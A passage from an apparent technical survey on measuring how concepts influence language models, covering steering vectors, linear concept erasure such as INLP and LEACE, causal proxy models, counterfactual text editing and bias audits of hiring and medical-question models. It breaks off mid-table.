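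The effect of an intervention also depends on the token position where it is applied. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, gave a model the text "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" and estimated how a small step along a "green" direction would change the probability of "green" as the next word. The estimated effect was 3.2 times as large at the word "green" as at the final position, seven positions later. A conceptual sensitivity computed only at the last token would have missed most of this influence.

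### What replaces the class logit

A language model that classifies reviews still has one output per class. *CEBaB* adapts TCAV to such models by taking the slope of each class's output along the CAV, which gives each review one sensitivity per star rating. It keeps the size of each sensitivity instead of counting how many are positive.

When a model continues a text, an analyst can compare the logits of two words that differ in a concept, such as "queen" and "king". This works only if the concept has such a pair. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has none, and that a single pair of words may differ in several concepts at once.

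Shafran and Geva instead add up the probabilities of all the tokens that express a concept, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. Let $p$ be the model's next-token probabilities, let $r$ be 1 for the concept's tokens and 0 for all others, and let $Jv$ be the change in the logits per unit step along a direction $v$. The rate at which the concept's total probability changes is then

$$\sigma_p(Jv)\ \cdot\ \sigma_p(r)\ \cdot\ \mathrm{Corr}_p(r, Jv),$$

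where $\sigma_p$ is a standard deviation and $\mathrm{Corr}_p$ a correlation, both weighted by $p$. They call the factors capacity (how much the step changes the output at all), responsiveness (how much room the concept's probability has to move) and alignment (whether the changes favour the concept's tokens).

For example, suppose a step raises the logits of all the concept's tokens by 1 per unit and leaves the other logits unchanged. If the concept's tokens have a total probability of $q$, the formula reduces to $q(1-q)$. The rate is 0.25 if $q$ is 0.5, but only about 0.001 if $q$ is 0.001. The same vector can therefore seem to have a large effect after one prompt and almost none after another. Measured in log-odds, the rate would be 1 in both cases.

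Shafran and Geva measured how much each factor matters by steering four models on 16,000 web texts towards 50 concepts. Compared with cases where all three factors were high, low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. With low alignment, the vector could make its own concept less likely. The best direction for a concept also varied a lot between texts. For most of the models, the directions for the same concept in two texts had a cosine similarity below 0.2, which is a problem for any method that uses the same CAV for every text.

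Whole answers need another measure. If the possible answers are known, the analyst can compare their probabilities, as Sadeghi and Becker do by subtracting the score of the best false answer from that of the true one. For free text, Wu and colleagues have a second language model rate each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the concept, how relevant it is to the instruction and how fluent it is. They combine the three ratings with a harmonic mean, so a zero on any of them makes the combined score zero. This score has no useful slope because the text changes in jumps, one token at a time, so the experimenter has to take a step of finite size along the concept vector and see what the model writes.

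### Vectors from pairs of texts

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that language models represent concepts as directions. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) note in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that it has at least three meanings: differences such as "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" are parallel, a linear probe can measure a concept, and adding a vector can change a concept without changing others.

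They connect the three at the model's last step. At that step, the model has one vector $\lambda$ for the text so far and one vector $\gamma$ for each word in its vocabulary, and a word's logit is $\lambda \cdot \gamma$. The log-odds of "queen" over "king" are therefore $\lambda \cdot (\gamma_{\text{queen}} - \gamma_{\text{king}})$, so the difference between the two word vectors acts as a probe for gender. Unlike a trained probe, it does not pick up correlations from a set of examples.

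However, adding this difference to $\lambda$ is not generally the right way to change the gender, because it can change other concepts too. Suppose the gender difference is $(1, 0)$ and the difference between an English word and its French translation is $(1, 1)$. Adding $(1, 0)$ to the text's vector raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 1, but also raises the log-odds of French over English by $(1,0)\cdot(1,1) = 1$. Adding $(1, -1)$ raises the gender log-odds by 1 and leaves the language log-odds unchanged. The reading direction for gender, $(1, 0)$, again differs from the writing direction, $(1, -1)$.

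In principle, the writing direction comes from pairs of texts that differ in the probability of only one concept, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". Such pairs are hard to find, so Park and colleagues instead multiply the reading direction by the inverse of the covariance matrix of all the word vectors. This method assumes that concepts that can vary independently, like gender and language, are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. Their experiments with LLaMA-2 support the approach, but the theory covers only yes-or-no concepts with matching word pairs, and only at the very end of the network.

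### Do directions that detect a concept also change behaviour?

Steering means adding a multiple of a concept vector to a model's activations while it generates text:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

This is the same operation as in a conceptual counterfactual, but the experimenter chooses the concept and the strength $\alpha$ instead of searching for them.

AxBench tested detection and steering for 500 concepts on two sizes of the model Gemma 2. A linear probe and the difference of means detected concepts equally well. Given one text with the concept and one without, each method scored the text with the concept higher about 94% of the time. But steering scored 0.239 out of 2 with the difference of means and only 0.098 with the probe's vector. A vector trained for both tasks together reached 0.543. Asking the model to include the concept was the most effective, at 0.894.

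GPT-4o mini wrote the positive training examples in AxBench's probe sets, while the negatives were ordinary answers from the Gemma model itself. All these vectors may therefore partly reflect the difference in style between the two models, as well as the concept.

Sadeghi and Becker made a more careful comparison by testing a whole range of directions between the two methods. With $\Delta$ for the difference of means and $\Sigma$ for the covariance of the activations within each group, their directions are

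$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is now a number that the analyst chooses. A small $\lambda$ gives something close to the linear discriminant, and a very large one gives the difference of means. They also adjusted the steering strength so that every direction disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. Otherwise a direction could win just by pushing harder.

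In all three models, the best direction for detection was nearer the discriminant, and the best direction for steering was nearer the difference of means. This held for both truthfulness and sentiment, and repeating the test at other layers gave the same result in 59 of 60 combinations. For truthfulness, the best probe direction had 21–64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, the two had about equal effects, and a direction between them had a 27–56% stronger effect than the difference of means, but that advantage shrank or disappeared when detection and steering were tested on matching texts.

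Shafran and Geva's capacity factor helps explain the gap. In their models, only a few directions, about 1% of the dimensions, had much effect on the output. Difference-of-means vectors had 26% more capacity than probe vectors. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to the high-capacity directions, median steering scores rose by 17–118%, depending on the model, while detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. The unrestricted probes had apparently relied partly on information that the rest of the network barely uses.

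Sparse autoencoders offer similar evidence. These networks learn, without labels, to reconstruct an activation from a few of the many directions they store, called features. In AxBench, choosing features by how well they detected a concept gave slightly worse steering than choosing them by their existing descriptions (scores of 0.157 and 0.165). Jørgensen and Hansen also chose features with labelled data, but first discarded those that seemed to have little influence on the output. Their results were much better, still below prompting but close to LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added weights.

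So in language models, as in image networks, how well a vector detects a concept is a poor predictor of how much it influences the output, and the difference of means is the better default for changing behaviour. Experiments still need control directions, because almost any large push changes what a model writes. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), an evaluation of 23 methods, includes as a control a difference of means computed after shuffling the examples' labels. In one of Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, a vector for "unknown" made three models answer "I don't know" on 18–44% more of the questions where their wrong answers varied between attempts. With a random direction that had the same side effect on unrelated text, the increase was 1–9%. On questions where the models kept repeating the same wrong answer, the "unknown" vector produced an increase of only 2–5%.

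Even successful steering does not explain a model's ordinary answers. If adding a "formality" vector makes a model recommend a different restaurant, the model can respond to that vector, but formality may have had nothing to do with the original recommendation. One way to test whether it did is to remove the concept and see whether the recommendation changes.

### Erasing a concept by projection

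Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) removes a concept from activations in rounds. It trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, deletes the part of each activation that lies along the classifier's vector $w$ (of length 1), and repeats:

$$x' = x - (w \cdot x)\,w.$$

INLP stops when a new classifier is no more accurate than always choosing the more common answer. Elazar and colleagues used it in amnesic probing, their test of which properties BERT relies on.

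The two-number layer with shared noise from the earlier stripes example shows what this removes. For restaurant reviews, let $s$ be 1 if the review praises the service and 0 if it criticises it, and let $n$ be the formality of the writing, which is unrelated to $s$. The layer records $(s + n,\ n)$. The table shows the results for two reviews with $n = 0.4$, and its last row uses LEACE, a newer method.

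| | Praises service | Criticises service |
|---|---|---|
| Original activation | (1.4, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.4) |
| INLP, one round | (0.9, 0.9) | (0.4, 0.4) |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| LEACE | (0.9, 0.4) | (0.9, 0.4) |

The first classifier finds the direction $(1, -1)$, which perfectly predicts whether the service is praised. Deleting that direction still leaves the two reviews different, because praise shifts the representation along $(1, 0)$ and part of that shift remains. INLP therefore needs a second round, which deletes everything left, including the formality. LEACE makes the two reviews identical and keeps the formality in the second number.

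LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, rests on a theorem about averages. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, as measured by any of the usual (convex) losses, exactly when all the groups have the same average activation. It follows that an eraser only needs to make the averages equal. Of all the linear ways to do that, LEACE chooses the one that changes the activations least on average:

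$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \bar{x}).$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. $W$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, $P$ picks out the part correlated with the concept, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. In the example, LEACE measures the service along $(1, -1)$ and subtracts it along $(1, 0)$. For a yes-or-no concept, LEACE removes at most one dimension.

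The choice of erasure method can change which layers appear to rely on a concept. The researchers repeated amnesic probing on BERT with 18 parts of speech, erasing them from one layer at a time. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still detect some of the information. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. With INLP, the damage to word prediction was greatest at layer 6, which would suggest that BERT relies on parts of speech there. With LEACE, there was little damage before layer 8, and the damage was greatest at layer 11.

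Even after perfect linear erasure, the nonlinear layers above may recover information that a linear classifier cannot. A score can also have the same average with and without the concept and still be useful for ranking, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes. Suppose every review without the concept scores 0, while 90% of those with it score 1 and the other 10% score −9. Both averages are 0, but a review with the concept outranks one without it 90% of the time.

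### Removing a concept is not reversing it

After LEACE, the two reviews in the example have the same activation, which corresponds to neither good nor bad service. Its first number, 0.9, is the value given by $s = 0.5$, the average of $s$ over a collection with equal numbers of good-service and bad-service reviews.

Let the model's rating be $4(a_1 - a_2)$, which equals $4s$. The rating is 4 for good service, 0 for bad service and 2 after erasure. Removing the concept from the favourable review therefore lowers its rating by 2, while changing the service from good to bad would lower it by 4. If 90% of the reviews in the collection praised the service, the erased activation would correspond to $s = 0.9$ and removal would lower the rating by only 0.4. The effect of the reversal would still be 4. (INLP would also give 4 here, but only because zero happens to mean bad service in this layer.)

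We cannot always fix this by rescaling. Suppose the output is $(2s - 1)^2$, which measures how strong the opinion of the service is. The output is 1 for both good and bad service, so reversing the opinion does not change it, but erasing the opinion reduces it to 0.

Erasure thus estimates what a model outputs when it has no information about the concept's value. This may resemble its output for a review that doesn't mention service, if such reviews lie near the average. Erasure is a reasonable way to test whether a model depends on a concept at all, but it is the wrong method for predicting how the model would rate the same restaurant with ruder waiters.

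### Damage to correlated information

The most common objection to erasure is that it also destroys other information. *LEACE* cites Kumar, Tan and Sharma, who argued from theory and experiments that INLP needlessly damages useful parts of the activations. The formality example shows how erasure can damage even an unrelated property, and correlated concepts are harder to protect.

Suppose a layer records service and food as two separate numbers, and that the food is good in 90% of the reviews that praise the service and 10% of the others. INLP first deletes the service number. A classifier can still predict praise for the service from the food number with 90% accuracy, so INLP deletes that number too. If the model's rating depends only on food, the analyst will see a large effect and attribute it to service.

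Of all the linear edits that would stop a linear classifier from detecting the service, LEACE changes the activations least, but it still changes the ratings of a model that ignores service. When half the reviews praise the service, LEACE lowers the food number by 0.4 for those reviews and raises it by 0.4 for the rest. Good food then counts as 0.6 in the first group and 1.4 in the second, instead of 1 in both.

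The usual control is to remove the same number of random directions, as Elazar and colleagues did. *LEACE* uses this control when erasing part-of-speech information from every layer of a model in turn. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, this erasure raised prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random erasure left it at 0.69. SAL, an older eraser that ignores correlations between activation dimensions, raised the error to 3.24, so using SAL alone would have made parts of speech look much more important than they are.

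The random control shows that the damage isn't just due to losing so many dimensions. It cannot show that the damage comes from losing the intended concept, because erasing random directions rarely removes anything as important as food. LEACE's own results also give some reason for doubt. The error of the two largest Pythia models rose to 3.57 and 3.20, while a predictor that uses only token frequencies would score 2.66. A model that had lost only parts of speech should not do worse than that, so erasing at every layer has probably pushed these models into states they never reach on real text.

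Another reply is to explicitly protect the information that matters. SPLINCE, which *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes, equalises the averages as LEACE does but also preserves the covariance between the activations and the label the model is supposed to predict. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) classes SPLINCE and LEACE as covariance-based methods, unlike INLP, which works by making trained classifiers fail. An analyst could also check directly whether a probe can still detect food after service is erased, and whether the ratings of a model known to ignore service stay the same.

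Male and female nurses' representations can also differ on average even when those of men and women overall do not. LEACE was used to erase gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, from which a classifier predicted each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But retraining the classifier on the erased representations raised the gap to 0.158.

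### CausaLM: training a representation without the concept

CausaLM, a method by Feder and colleagues, retrains the language model instead of projecting its activations. According to *CEBaB*, it adds adversarial tasks to the training. One part of the network is trained to predict a concept, such as service, while the representation is trained to make that prediction fail. The training also preserves information about "control concepts", such as food, that might otherwise be lost along with the information about service. The estimated effect of the concept is the difference between the predictions made from the new representation and from the original one.

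This method addresses the objection about correlated information more directly than INLP does, and the erasure need not be linear because the whole network can adapt. However, it protects only the control concepts the analyst lists. It also requires access to the model's training procedure, and it compares two separately trained representations, so some of the difference may come from the retraining itself. Like projection, it estimates the effect of removing information about the service, and its "counterfactual representation" does not represent a review with the opposite opinion.

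### Causal proxy models

To estimate the effect of reversing a concept, a method needs some information about what the reversed text would look like. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal proxy models, which learn this from pairs of reviews. The proxy is a second model trained to give the same output as the studied model on an ordinary review, and to predict from that review alone what the studied model would output if one concept had a different value.

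In the simpler of the two versions, the researchers append a special token to the review that means, for example, "service becomes negative". They train the proxy to match the studied model's output on a version of the review with negative service. After training, the proxy needs only the original review and the token.

The other version reserves part of the proxy's hidden state for each concept. To change the service to negative, the researchers run the proxy on another review with negative service, copy the "service" part of its hidden state, and paste it into the run on the original review. This is called an interchange intervention. The other review may also differ in food or noise, but the training target has the original food and noise, so training penalises the proxy if the "service" part carries information about them.

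The pairs came from the restaurant reviews in *CEBaB*. People had edited reviews to change one concept, which gave 19,684 training pairs. As a substitute for edited pairs, the researchers also matched each review with a different one that had the same labels except for the target concept. This gave 74,574 pairs with no editing, but two such reviews can differ in many ways that the labels do not cover.

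An analyst who already has thousands of edited reviews can compute an average causal effect from them without a proxy. The proxy can also estimate the effect for a new review that nobody has edited. But this estimate is a prediction about the studied model, made by another network that may work differently inside. Wu and colleagues suggest avoiding this mismatch by replacing the original model with the proxy, which predicted ratings about as well.

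## Changing a concept in a text

Causal proxy models learn from pairs of texts that differ in one concept, and someone has to produce those pairs. For images, Goyal and colleagues could paste the same object into each photograph and leave the other pixels alone, but an opinion about service can't be pasted into a review. In a toy example from *CEBaB*, a diner writes "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." Adding a sentence about a friendly waiter would make the review contradict itself. To make the service positive, a writer has to replace the rude waiter with a friendly one and change "but" to "and", because the contrast is gone. The classifier receives both changes at once and might respond to the missing "but".

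A text can also express good service in many correct ways, such as by mentioning a friendly waiter, quick refills or a manager who remembers the guests. A classifier's output may differ for each.

### The effect for one text

*CEBaB* defines the individual causal concept effect (ICaCE) for this setting. Let $u$ be the circumstances behind a text, here one diner's evening at one restaurant. Let $x_u$ be the review and $f$ the model. The effect of changing concept $C$ to the value $c'$ is

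$$\text{ICaCE}(x_u, c') = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(C = c',\ U = u)] - f(x_u).$$

The first term is an average because the same evening with better service could have led to several different reviews. In practice, researchers usually have one changed review $x'$ and compute $f(x') - f(x_u)$. If the model outputs a probability for each star rating, the ICaCE has one entry per rating. If the probability of five stars rises from 0.2 to 0.7, the five-star entry is 0.5. Averaging the ICaCEs over many reviews gives an estimate of the CaCE for reviews of that kind.

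Nobody can observe the review a diner would have written if only the waiter had been different. Researchers have found four substitutes for that review.

### Editing by people

*CEBaB* started from 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants on the booking site OpenTable. The concepts were food, service, ambiance and noise, and a review could be positive or negative about each, or not mention it. Crowdworkers received a review and a goal, such as making the opinion of the food negative or removing any opinion of the noise, and edited the review while trying to keep everything else the same. The edits brought the collection to 15,089 texts.

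Five workers then labelled each text for the concepts, and five gave it a star rating. For 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the goal. This shows that the target concept changed, but not that everything else stayed the same. The labels for the other three concepts are only a partial check, because an edit can also change something outside the four labelled concepts. One worker, asked to make the noise negative, replaced "a HOTEL restaurant" with "an extremely loud restaurant". The rating fell from three stars to one, but the edit had also removed the remark about the hotel.

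In another pair, one version begins "We hated our afternoon" and the other "We loved our afternoon". The first is labeled as negative about the ambiance and the second as not mentioning it. Under these labels, the rise from one star to five counts as the effect of removing a complaint about ambiance, although the edit reversed the diner's whole opinion.

Errors like this may help explain why the average effects do not add up. Changing the service from negative to positive raised the human ratings by 0.98 stars on average. Changing it from negative to not mentioned raised them by 0.91, and from not mentioned to positive by 0.53, a total of 1.44. The two figures would match if every review had exactly one version of each kind. But the averages come from different sets of texts, and some edits meant to hide an opinion probably changed more than that.

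The collection contains two separate edits for each of 176 combinations of a review and a goal. The majority ratings of the two edits mostly differed by at most one star. One star is less than the average effect of changing the food from negative to positive (1.84 stars), but more than that of noise (0.72 stars). A single pair is therefore weak evidence about the effect of noise, but an average over many pairs is more informative if the editors' choices vary at random.

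### Matching with another real text

Matching uses a second review that someone else wrote, as in the unedited training pairs for causal proxy models. For the lobster review, a suitable match would praise the food, the ambiance and the service and not mention the noise, but it might be about pizza instead of lobster. The estimated effect is the difference between the model's outputs for the two reviews.

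Differences in dishes, length and style average out over many matches if they are unrelated to the service, but not if, for example, people who praise the service tend to write longer reviews.

A longer list of concepts makes matches harder to find. The job applications in *LIBERTy* have seven concepts besides gender and the applicant's quality. These seven can combine in 1,728 ways, but the benchmark sets aside only 500 texts for the explanation methods. One of its matching methods therefore accepts a text with one mismatched concept when no exact match exists.

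Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, search for texts that are similar overall. They train a network to convert reviews into vectors, so that a review lies close to correctly edited versions of itself and to real reviews with the right labels, and far from versions in which the wrong concept has changed. To estimate an effect, they take the nearest reviews with the desired value of the concept. This can be up to 1,000 times faster than having a language model write the changed text. Averaging over the ten nearest reviews reduces the effect of random differences between texts, but using too many reviews brings in poor matches.

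### Editing by a language model

Gat and colleagues also use ChatGPT to edit the reviews. Their prompt lists the concept to change and the concepts to hold fixed, which they choose using a causal graph. ChatGPT should hold confounders fixed. It may change mediators, which are concepts that the target concept influences and that in turn influence the text, unless the analyst wants only the direct effect. If the graph is wrong, the edited review may be fluent but hold the wrong concepts fixed, which would lead to a wrong estimate of the effect.

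An edit can also follow its instructions too literally. In *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o rewrote negative film reviews as positive ones. One reviewer had called a film the worst and generously given it a score of 2 instead of 1. In the edited version, the film was the best but still scored 2. The edit changed little besides the opinion, as intended, but it produced a review that hardly anyone would write.

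### Regeneration from a known causal model

*LIBERTy* generates both the original texts and the changed ones, so the researchers know the process behind both. In its three datasets, a model predicts workplace violence from interviews with nurses, a disease from medical forum posts, and a job applicant's quality from a personal statement. A structural causal model (SCM) sets the value of each concept, and GPT-4o writes a text of about 300 words expressing those values.

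For the job applications, education runs from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate), and its equation is

$$E = \text{round}\big(0.4\,(R + A + G) + \epsilon_E\big),$$

limited to that range. $R$, $A$ and $G$ are number codes for race, age group and gender, and $\epsilon_E$ is random noise. Consider a woman ($G = 0$) with $R = 1$, $A = 1$ and noise of 0.4. The sum is 1.2, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. Pearl's procedure gives the counterfactual for a man in three steps:

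1. **Abduction** recovers the noise behind the original text. Here it is 0.4, which the researchers recorded when they generated the applicant. For a real application, an analyst would have to infer it.
2. **Action** overwrites the concept, so $G$ becomes 1.
3. **Prediction** runs the equations again with the same noise. The sum is now 1.6, which rounds to 2, a master's degree. The new value then enters the equations for work experience, volunteering and certificates, and GPT-4o writes a statement from the results.

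The equations are simplified guesses, loosely based on US labour statistics. They are acceptable for testing explanation methods, where the aim is to learn how a model responds to these texts, but not as evidence about real applicants.

The procedure works only if the writing step also keeps its noise fixed. A language model normally draws each token at random from its predicted probabilities. Nobody records those draws, so the original and the counterfactual could differ for reasons unrelated to gender. *LIBERTy* therefore uses deterministic decoding, in which the model always chooses the most probable token, so the text depends only on the prompt. One could instead average over several counterfactuals or control the random draws.

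With deterministic decoding, each combination of concepts would produce only one text, usually a bland one. The researchers restore variety by giving GPT-4o a persona and a template, which they treat as further noise terms. For the job applications, they had 990 personas and 1,235 templates based on 342 real personal statements. An applicant's counterfactual uses the same persona and template as the original text.

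Even so, changing one value in a prompt can change words throughout the text. In one pair of interviews, a male nurse in a psychiatric department becomes a female nurse in intensive care, because gender influences department in the SCM. But the man also says he first trained as a registered nurse, while the woman says she started as a licensed practical nurse, and the SCM has no equation for that part of their history. The second interview is an exact counterfactual of the whole process, including GPT-4o's tendencies in generating text, but an analyst might not want to count those tendencies as part of the effect of gender.

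In a check, 13 annotators could find or infer 94% of the concept values in the texts, but only 85% in the job applications. If a reader cannot find a concept's value, a measured effect near zero may mean that the text never properly expressed that value.

### How the assumptions compare with those for images

Each way of changing a text has a counterpart for images, but the assumptions fail in different places.

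| Method for texts | What it assumes | Counterpart for images |
|---|---|---|
| Editing by people | The edit changes everything that expresses the concept and nothing else | Pasting in an object, which leaves the other pixels identical but may look out of place |
| Matching | The listed concepts, or the measure of similarity, cover every systematic difference between the texts | Comparing similar photographs, where even more properties are unlabelled |
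| Editing by a language model | The model obeys the list of concepts to hold fixed | Editing with a diffusion model, which may alter the main object along with its background |
| Regeneration from an SCM | The equations and recorded noise determine the whole text | Redrawing a coloured bar, where the program changes only the colour |

Text edits are easier to inspect than image edits because a word-by-word comparison shows exactly what changed, whereas an image generator may alter every pixel slightly. But a text edit can change the meaning of words it leaves in place. "The waiter remembered us" is a compliment after praise for the service and perhaps a complaint after a story about an argument. Pasting an object into an image doesn't change the surrounding pixels, although it can change how a viewer interprets the scene.

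### Direct and total effects

As with ageing faces, researchers can measure either the direct or the total effect of changing a concept in a text, but they use the names CaCE and ICaCE for both. To test whether "male" influences a classifier for "doctor", Goyal and colleagues would ideally replace each male doctor with a woman dressed and positioned in the same way. The workers who edited reviews for *CEBaB* also tried to hold the other concepts fixed, so both approaches measure the direct effect. *LIBERTy* measures the total effect by letting a change of gender alter education and everything that depends on it.

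The difference is easy to overlook in restaurant reviews because their causal graph has no links between the four concepts. In a real restaurant, a louder dining room would probably have a worse ambiance. An edit that adds noise but keeps the ambiance pleasant leaves out the part of noise's total effect that comes through ambiance.

A simple hiring model shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that changing gender from female to male raises the chance of having a degree from 0.4 to 0.7, and that the model looks only at the degree. It outputs $f = 1$ for applicants with a degree and $f = 0$ for the rest. If the degree stays fixed at $d$, the effect of gender is

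$$f(\text{male}, d) - f(\text{female}, d) = d - d = 0.$$

If the degree may change, the average effect is

$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid do(\text{male})] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid do(\text{female})] = 0.7 - 0.4 = 0.3.$$

The direct effect is 0 and the total effect 0.3, for the same model and the same concept.

Estimating individual total effects requires stronger assumptions than estimating their average. The same two chances are compatible with either 30% of people gaining a degree and nobody losing one, or 60% gaining a degree and 30% losing one. The average is 0.3 in both cases, but the model's output changes for 30% of people in the first and 90% in the second. Statistics on the education of men and women cannot show which case is right. *LIBERTy* has a definite answer for each applicant only because its researchers chose the equations.

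A language model that edits a text to show a total effect must also predict how the mediators would change, which seems difficult. On the job applications, a prompt that held all the other concepts fixed came slightly closer to the total effects than one that let the mediators change. Matching on every other concept has a similar problem, because it holds education, a mediator, fixed and so estimates the direct effect.

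### Which effect a bias audit needs

The direct effect is the better starting point for an audit of unequal treatment, because it shows whether a model responds differently to two applicants with the same qualifications. Estimating it requires no assumptions about how gender influences education. Several hiring audits make this comparison. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gives models identical résumés under different names and asks, among other things, how qualified each candidate is and how much they should earn. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tests thirteen models, each on 24,024 pairs of résumés for Black and white applicants and 48,048 pairs for men and women.

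Changing a name is an imperfect way to change one concept, because a name can also suggest age or social class. The measured effect may then combine the effects of several concepts, as it does when an image editor changes the features that make a face look male or female.

A model with a direct effect of zero can still do harm. If the hiring model in the example requires a degree for a job that does not need one, it passes an inequality in education on to hiring, and only the total effect captures this. But a total effect of 0.3 does not show that the model is unfair, because a fair test of skills the job requires could also produce it. In the equations for job applications in *LIBERTy*, gender influences an applicant's quality only through education and its consequences. A perfect predictor of quality would therefore have a total effect of gender but would not need a direct effect.

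An auditor can also measure something in between by holding fixed the mediators that are justified criteria for the job and letting others change. For example, the auditor could keep the degree the same but let career breaks differ. Someone then has to decide explicitly which differences between applicants an employer may legitimately consider, which is the disputed judgement.

Whether an effect counts as direct also depends on which mediators the analyst chooses. *Thought Branches* (2025) studied language models that write out their reasoning before deciding on a résumé. For eight résumés, it used a regression to compare decisions about a Black woman and a white man. On average, the sentences that appeared in the model's reasoning, such as those calling a candidate overqualified, accounted for 77.5% of the effect. That part is indirect if the analyst treats those sentences as mediators,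 but it belongs to the direct effect if the question is how the model treats two applicants with the same qualifications.

### Separating the concept from the rewording

Null edits are as necessary for texts as for images, since rewording alone may change a model's answer. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, use paraphrases as null edits. They swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions where it was not clinically relevant, and recorded how often a model's diagnosis changed. As a baseline, they used GPT-5.2 to paraphrase one sentence in each question, changing about as many tokens as the gender swap did.

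An 8-billion-parameter model changed its answer in 14.9% of cases after the gender swap and in 14.1% after the paraphrase, a difference that was not statistically significant. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the rates were 7.4% and 6.0%, and the difference was significant. Without the paraphrase baseline, an auditor might have attributed every change after the gender swap to gender.

The result for the smaller model does not rule out an effect of gender. The reported p-value of 0.272 implies a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so the data are compatible with gender raising the rate by up to about three points. Paraphrasing can also change the meaning slightly, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, and such changes would make the baseline too high and hide a real effect.

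They then repeated an earlier study that had found language models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. It used 100 patient descriptions and three yes-or-no questions about care. Each edit swapped the patient's gender, removed it, or made the writing more uncertain or more expressive. With two models and five measures of change, this gave 120 tests. Only five were significant after correction for the number of tests, all for expressive writing on the smaller model.

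Repeating the same prompt is not a sufficient baseline. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 had effects larger than the random variation between repeated answers, but 12 of those could not be distinguished from the effects of paraphrasing. The amount of text a paraphrase changes also matters. As the share of changed tokens rose from 5% to 60%, the share of changed answers to one question rose from 6% to 14%. Comparing a long rewrite with a one-word paraphrase would therefore make almost any concept look influential.

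The method can detect strong effects. When the researchers swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, the smaller model changed its answer in 87% of cases, 84 percentage points more often than after a paraphrase.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) raises the related concern that, in audits of language models' decisions, the audit's design can have effects about as large as those of demographic bias.

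Counting changed answers is a poor way to find a small but consistent effect. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues asked two models whether the subject of a biography was a professor or a nurse. For the larger model, swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, reducing the odds by roughly 40%. Few answers changed, because the model usually favored one answer strongly. A signed average such as the CaCE can reveal this kind of shift, since random effects of rewording tend to cancel out.

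Rewording errors do not cancel if they mostly go in one direction. Reber and colleagues studied this problem in reward models, which score language models' answers and help train them. Suppose a positive tone adds 1 to the score and typos subtract 0.4. A positive answer with typos then scores 0.6. If GPT-4o makes the tone negative but also fixes the typos, the new score is 0, so the estimated effect of tone is 0.6 instead of 1. A negative answer with typos scores −0.4, and its positive rewrite without typos scores 1, so the estimate is 1.4. These two errors cancel only if the collection contains equal numbers of both kinds of original answer.

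The researchers solve this by rewriting the answer twice. The language model makes the positive answer negative, then makes it positive again, and the researchers compare the two rewritten versions. Neither has typos, so the scores are 1 and 0 and the estimate is correct. The second rewrite also lets them check whether only the tone had changed, because restoring it should then restore the original distribution of scores. On a set of chatbot answers, it did not, which shows that the rewriting had changed something else.

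Reber and colleagues prove that this method estimates a concept's effect correctly on average under two conditions. The unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must add to the score independently of the concept. If making an answer positive also makes it longer, and making it negative makes it shorter, the method still counts the effect of length as an effect of tone.

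## How well explanations predict measured effects on text models

Researchers can test an explanation method by giving it only the first text of a counterfactual pair and checking how well it predicts the measured effect, which is the change in the model's output from the first text to the second. Two benchmarks test methods this way and rank them very differently. *CEBaB* uses reviews that people edited, and *LIBERTy* uses texts regenerated from a known causal model.

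### Scoring an explanation

For a classifier with five star ratings, the measured ICaCE is a list of five changes in probability. Call this list $e$, and call the list that an explanation predicts $m$. *CEBaB* compares them in three ways:

$$1 - \frac{e \cdot m}{\lVert e\rVert\,\lVert m\rVert}, \qquad \lVert e - m\rVert, \qquad \big|\,\lVert e\rVert - \lVert m\rVert\,\big|.$$

The first is the cosine distance, which depends only on direction. It is 0 if the two lists point the same way, 1 if they are perpendicular and 2 if they are opposite. The second is the L2 distance, which depends on both direction and size. The third is the norm difference, which depends only on size. The ICaCE error is the average of one of these distances over all the pairs. *LIBERTy* also averages the three into a single number.

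Gat and colleagues proposed a weaker requirement called order-faithfulness. A method is order-faithful if it ranks one concept change above another exactly when the first has the larger causal effect. *LIBERTy* turns this into a score. For two changes to the same text, it subtracts one measured effect from the other, does the same with the predicted effects, and computes the share of entries in the two differences whose signs match.

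For a classifier that outputs only "positive" and "negative", the table gives the change in the probability of "positive". The change for "negative" has the same size but the opposite sign.

| | Measured | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food changes from bad to good | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
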